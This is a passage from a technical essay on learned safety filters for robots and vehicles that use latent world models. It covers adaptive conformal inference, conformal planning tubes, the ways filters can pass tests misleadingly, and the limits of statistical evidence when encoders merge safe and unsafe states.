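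The model's predictions barely helped identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on the door task, and a measure of distance from the training data scored 0.47. Restricting actions to the range in the data reduced the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 percent on that task but made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube.

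Tian and colleagues got better results with a different check. They trained a small network to take two successive latents and infer the sum of the actions between them, then penalized plans whose actions did not match that sum. Success on the door task rose from 39 to 76 percent. The penalty makes the planner less likely to exploit the model, but it does not restore exchangeability.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters on random actions and left extending this to a planner's proposals for future work. Their planner does not use the filter's score, but it plans again each time the filter rejects a proposal, so it has more chances to propose a hazardous action that the filter misses.

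### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability and corrects the threshold while the machine runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply it to latent safety filters in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. At each step, the filter predicts a safety value for the action. After the next observation, it computes an updated value and records how much the prediction exceeded it. These past overestimates determine a margin for the next decision, and the backup policy takes over if the predicted value minus the margin is too low.

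An error is a shortfall larger than the margin. The filter adjusts its working error level $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01, so four correct steps offset one error. If $\alpha_t$ falls far enough, the margin becomes infinite and the filter has to use the backup.

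Over T steps, the error rate exceeds α by at most (max{$\alpha_1$, 1 − $\alpha_1$} + λ)/(Tλ). If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the error rate over 1,000 steps is at most 21.7 percent. This limit holds even if conditions change, but up to 217 steps may still be errors, and they may all occur close together beside an obstacle.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. They also state that, in the long run, the learned value will stay above the threshold in at least a fraction 1 − α of the steps where the ordinary controller acts. This does not follow from an average over all steps, because if the ordinary controller acts in only half of the steps and makes all the errors, its error rate can be 2α.

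They tested the filter in a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. A step counts as unsafe in the table if the learned safety value is too low.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | none | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
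| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

At α = 0.2, the car had about a quarter as many unsafe steps with the adaptive filter as with the fixed one, and it reached as many goals. With either filter, it reached only a fifth as many goals as it did without one.

The guarantee applies to the learned value, not to true safety. In these experiments, the updated value included the true distance to the nearest obstacle, so the filter could detect some errors that would be undetectable from the latent alone. If the classifier used only the latent, neither the prediction nor the update would reflect information the encoder had dropped, such as the temperature in the battery example.

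### Conformal planning in a latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to plan whole paths. The method measures how far the latent model's one-step predictions are from the encoded next images and sets an error region that covers most of these differences. The planner then surrounds its path with a tube wide enough for errors of that size at every step, and requires the tube to stay on the safe side of a learned constraint classifier.

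To cover a path of T steps with probability 1 − δ, the method calibrates each step at a miss rate of δ/T, where a miss means that the error falls outside its region. For δ = 0.1 and ten steps, each step has a miss rate of 1 percent, so the chance of a miss at any of the ten steps is at most 10 × 1 = 10 percent, even if the errors depend on one another. In the experiments, each task had its own constraint: a joint angle for a two-joint arm, a maximum height for an arm carrying a cube, and a bump that a rope held by two arms had to clear. The table shows the share of runs that kept to the constraint, with 35 runs per task for the full method.

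| Planner | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| With the constraint but no tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| With a latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference on two of the three tasks. But 35 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 8.2 percent, by the earlier bound.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than a reader might infer from the table. It bounds the probability that the latents stay in the tube but doesn't cover the classifier's errors, which are calibrated separately. It also assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, the team keeps the tube inside the region where most calibration latents lie, but an unfamiliar state can have the same latent as a familiar one. The proof also linearizes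 the latent model around the planned path and doesn't account for the approximation error.

The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but the appendix says they come from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the model trained on those transitions, its errors there are probably smaller than on new ones, which casts doubt on the calibration. For the rope, the team set the miss rate to 0.4. Even if that rate applies to the whole path, the theorem guarantees only a 60 percent chance of staying in the tube, so it does not predict the perfect record in the rope experiments.

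### Safe runs with an uninformative latent

A test measures the controller, the filter and the surroundings together. Suppose a car's controller always keeps to the middle of an empty road, and the filter's latent is the same number for every image. Ten thousand runs without a collision would show that this combination fails in at most 0.03 percent of such runs. They would show nothing about the latent, and the bound would no longer apply if an engineer installed a controller that overtakes. In a less extreme case, many of the 59 cart-and-pole encoders that passed every test run had large estimated fiber defects.

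A filter can also pass a test by using a cue that happens to accompany the hazard. Suppose every trial with the pan begins with cold wax and the same hotplate setting. Time spent over the hotplate then predicts the temperature, so a filter that tracks only time will lift the pan before the wax overheats. If someone puts down a pan that is already hot, the wax will overheat before the filter reacts.

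Testers can also miss a failure because of how they measure it. In the hot-patch simulation, anyone who judged the color-only filter from the color images would have recorded a success while the vehicle overheated. Testers need a sensor that detects the hazard, even if the robot will not carry one.

A filter that refuses every action has a perfect safety record whenever standing still is safe. In the pouring experiment, both calibrated filters allowed spills from 14 percent of full bottles, so tests with only full bottles would have shown no difference between them, even though the camera-only filter refused far more harmless pours. A filter's miss rate should therefore be reported together with how often it refuses harmless actions.

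The reverse inference fails as well, because a classifier or backup policy can misuse information that the latent contains.

### Tests that isolate the hazard

A tester can check whether a filter responds to a hazard by changing only the hazard, as Mootz and colleagues did with their scene pairs. They combined a grid of ball positions with a range of velocities and actions, which gave 1,794 suitable pairs, and drew 600 at random. A filter that fails to separate even one pair is certainly wrong about one of its two scenes. Separating a pair shows only that the filter can respond to the block in that setting.

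Deliberate search finds failures that random trials would rarely reach. For planners, Tian and colleagues suggest running the search once per problem, carrying out the plan after every round, and counting the problems that the planner solves after one round but fails after a later one. About 50 problems are enough for a first look. The failure rate in such a search is not the failure rate in use, but it can help estimate that rate. If a filter fails in 30 percent of scenes with a half-hidden obstacle, and such scenes occur in one in a thousand runs, they account for failures in 0.03 percent of runs. This estimate depends on knowing how common the scenes are, and it leaves out any kind of failure that the search did not find.

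Probes can check whether a latent space captures a specific quantity before anyone builds a filter. Most moments are safe, so probes need a measure that those moments do not dominate, such as balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe moments. The probe on color images of the wax had a balanced accuracy of only 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Looking at the cases where two models disagree also helps. On the rice task, the camera-only world model predicted 98.2 percent of outcomes correctly, and the model with touch predicted 98.5 percent. Where they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75 percent of the time. Such cases were rare in the test data, but a robot that often handles opaque bottles could encounter them every day.

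Reports should list misses by type of hazard, with the number of trials for each. If a test includes 1,000 hazards, only 20 of which involve a block, and there are no misses, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 0.3 percent overall but 13.9 percent for blocks.

### The case for statistical evidence

A defender of learned filters can reply that engineering has always relied on statistical evidence. A manufacturer tests a sample of brake pads from a batch, accepts a small error rate and watches for complaints, without proving that every pad is sound. By that standard, it seems unfair to ask for a proof about every state that an encoder might merge.

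The reply holds for many uses. A kitchen robot that spills rice once in a hundred pours may be acceptable, and about 300 trials without a spill can support that rate at 95 percent confidence. The trials have to resemble the robot's real work, and someone has to keep checking that they still do. A fixed task in a closed factory cell meets these conditions far more easily than driving among pedestrians who react to the car.

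Statistical evidence from tests is inadequate when the tolerable failure rate is too low to verify in a practical number of runs. If a failure can kill someone and the target is at most one failure in a million runs, showing that the system meets it with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. Engineers of conventional machines have the same problem, but they can often combine a few tests with knowledge of the mechanism. If they know how a brake pad's friction changes with heat, they can test it at several temperatures and infer how it behaves at the temperatures in between. Engineers usually lack such knowledge of a learned encoder, which may give nearly the same representation to a safe state and an unsafe one.

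Testing has to start over whenever the encoder is retrained. The new encoder can merge states that the old one kept separate, so the old encoder's clean runs no longer count toward the bound.
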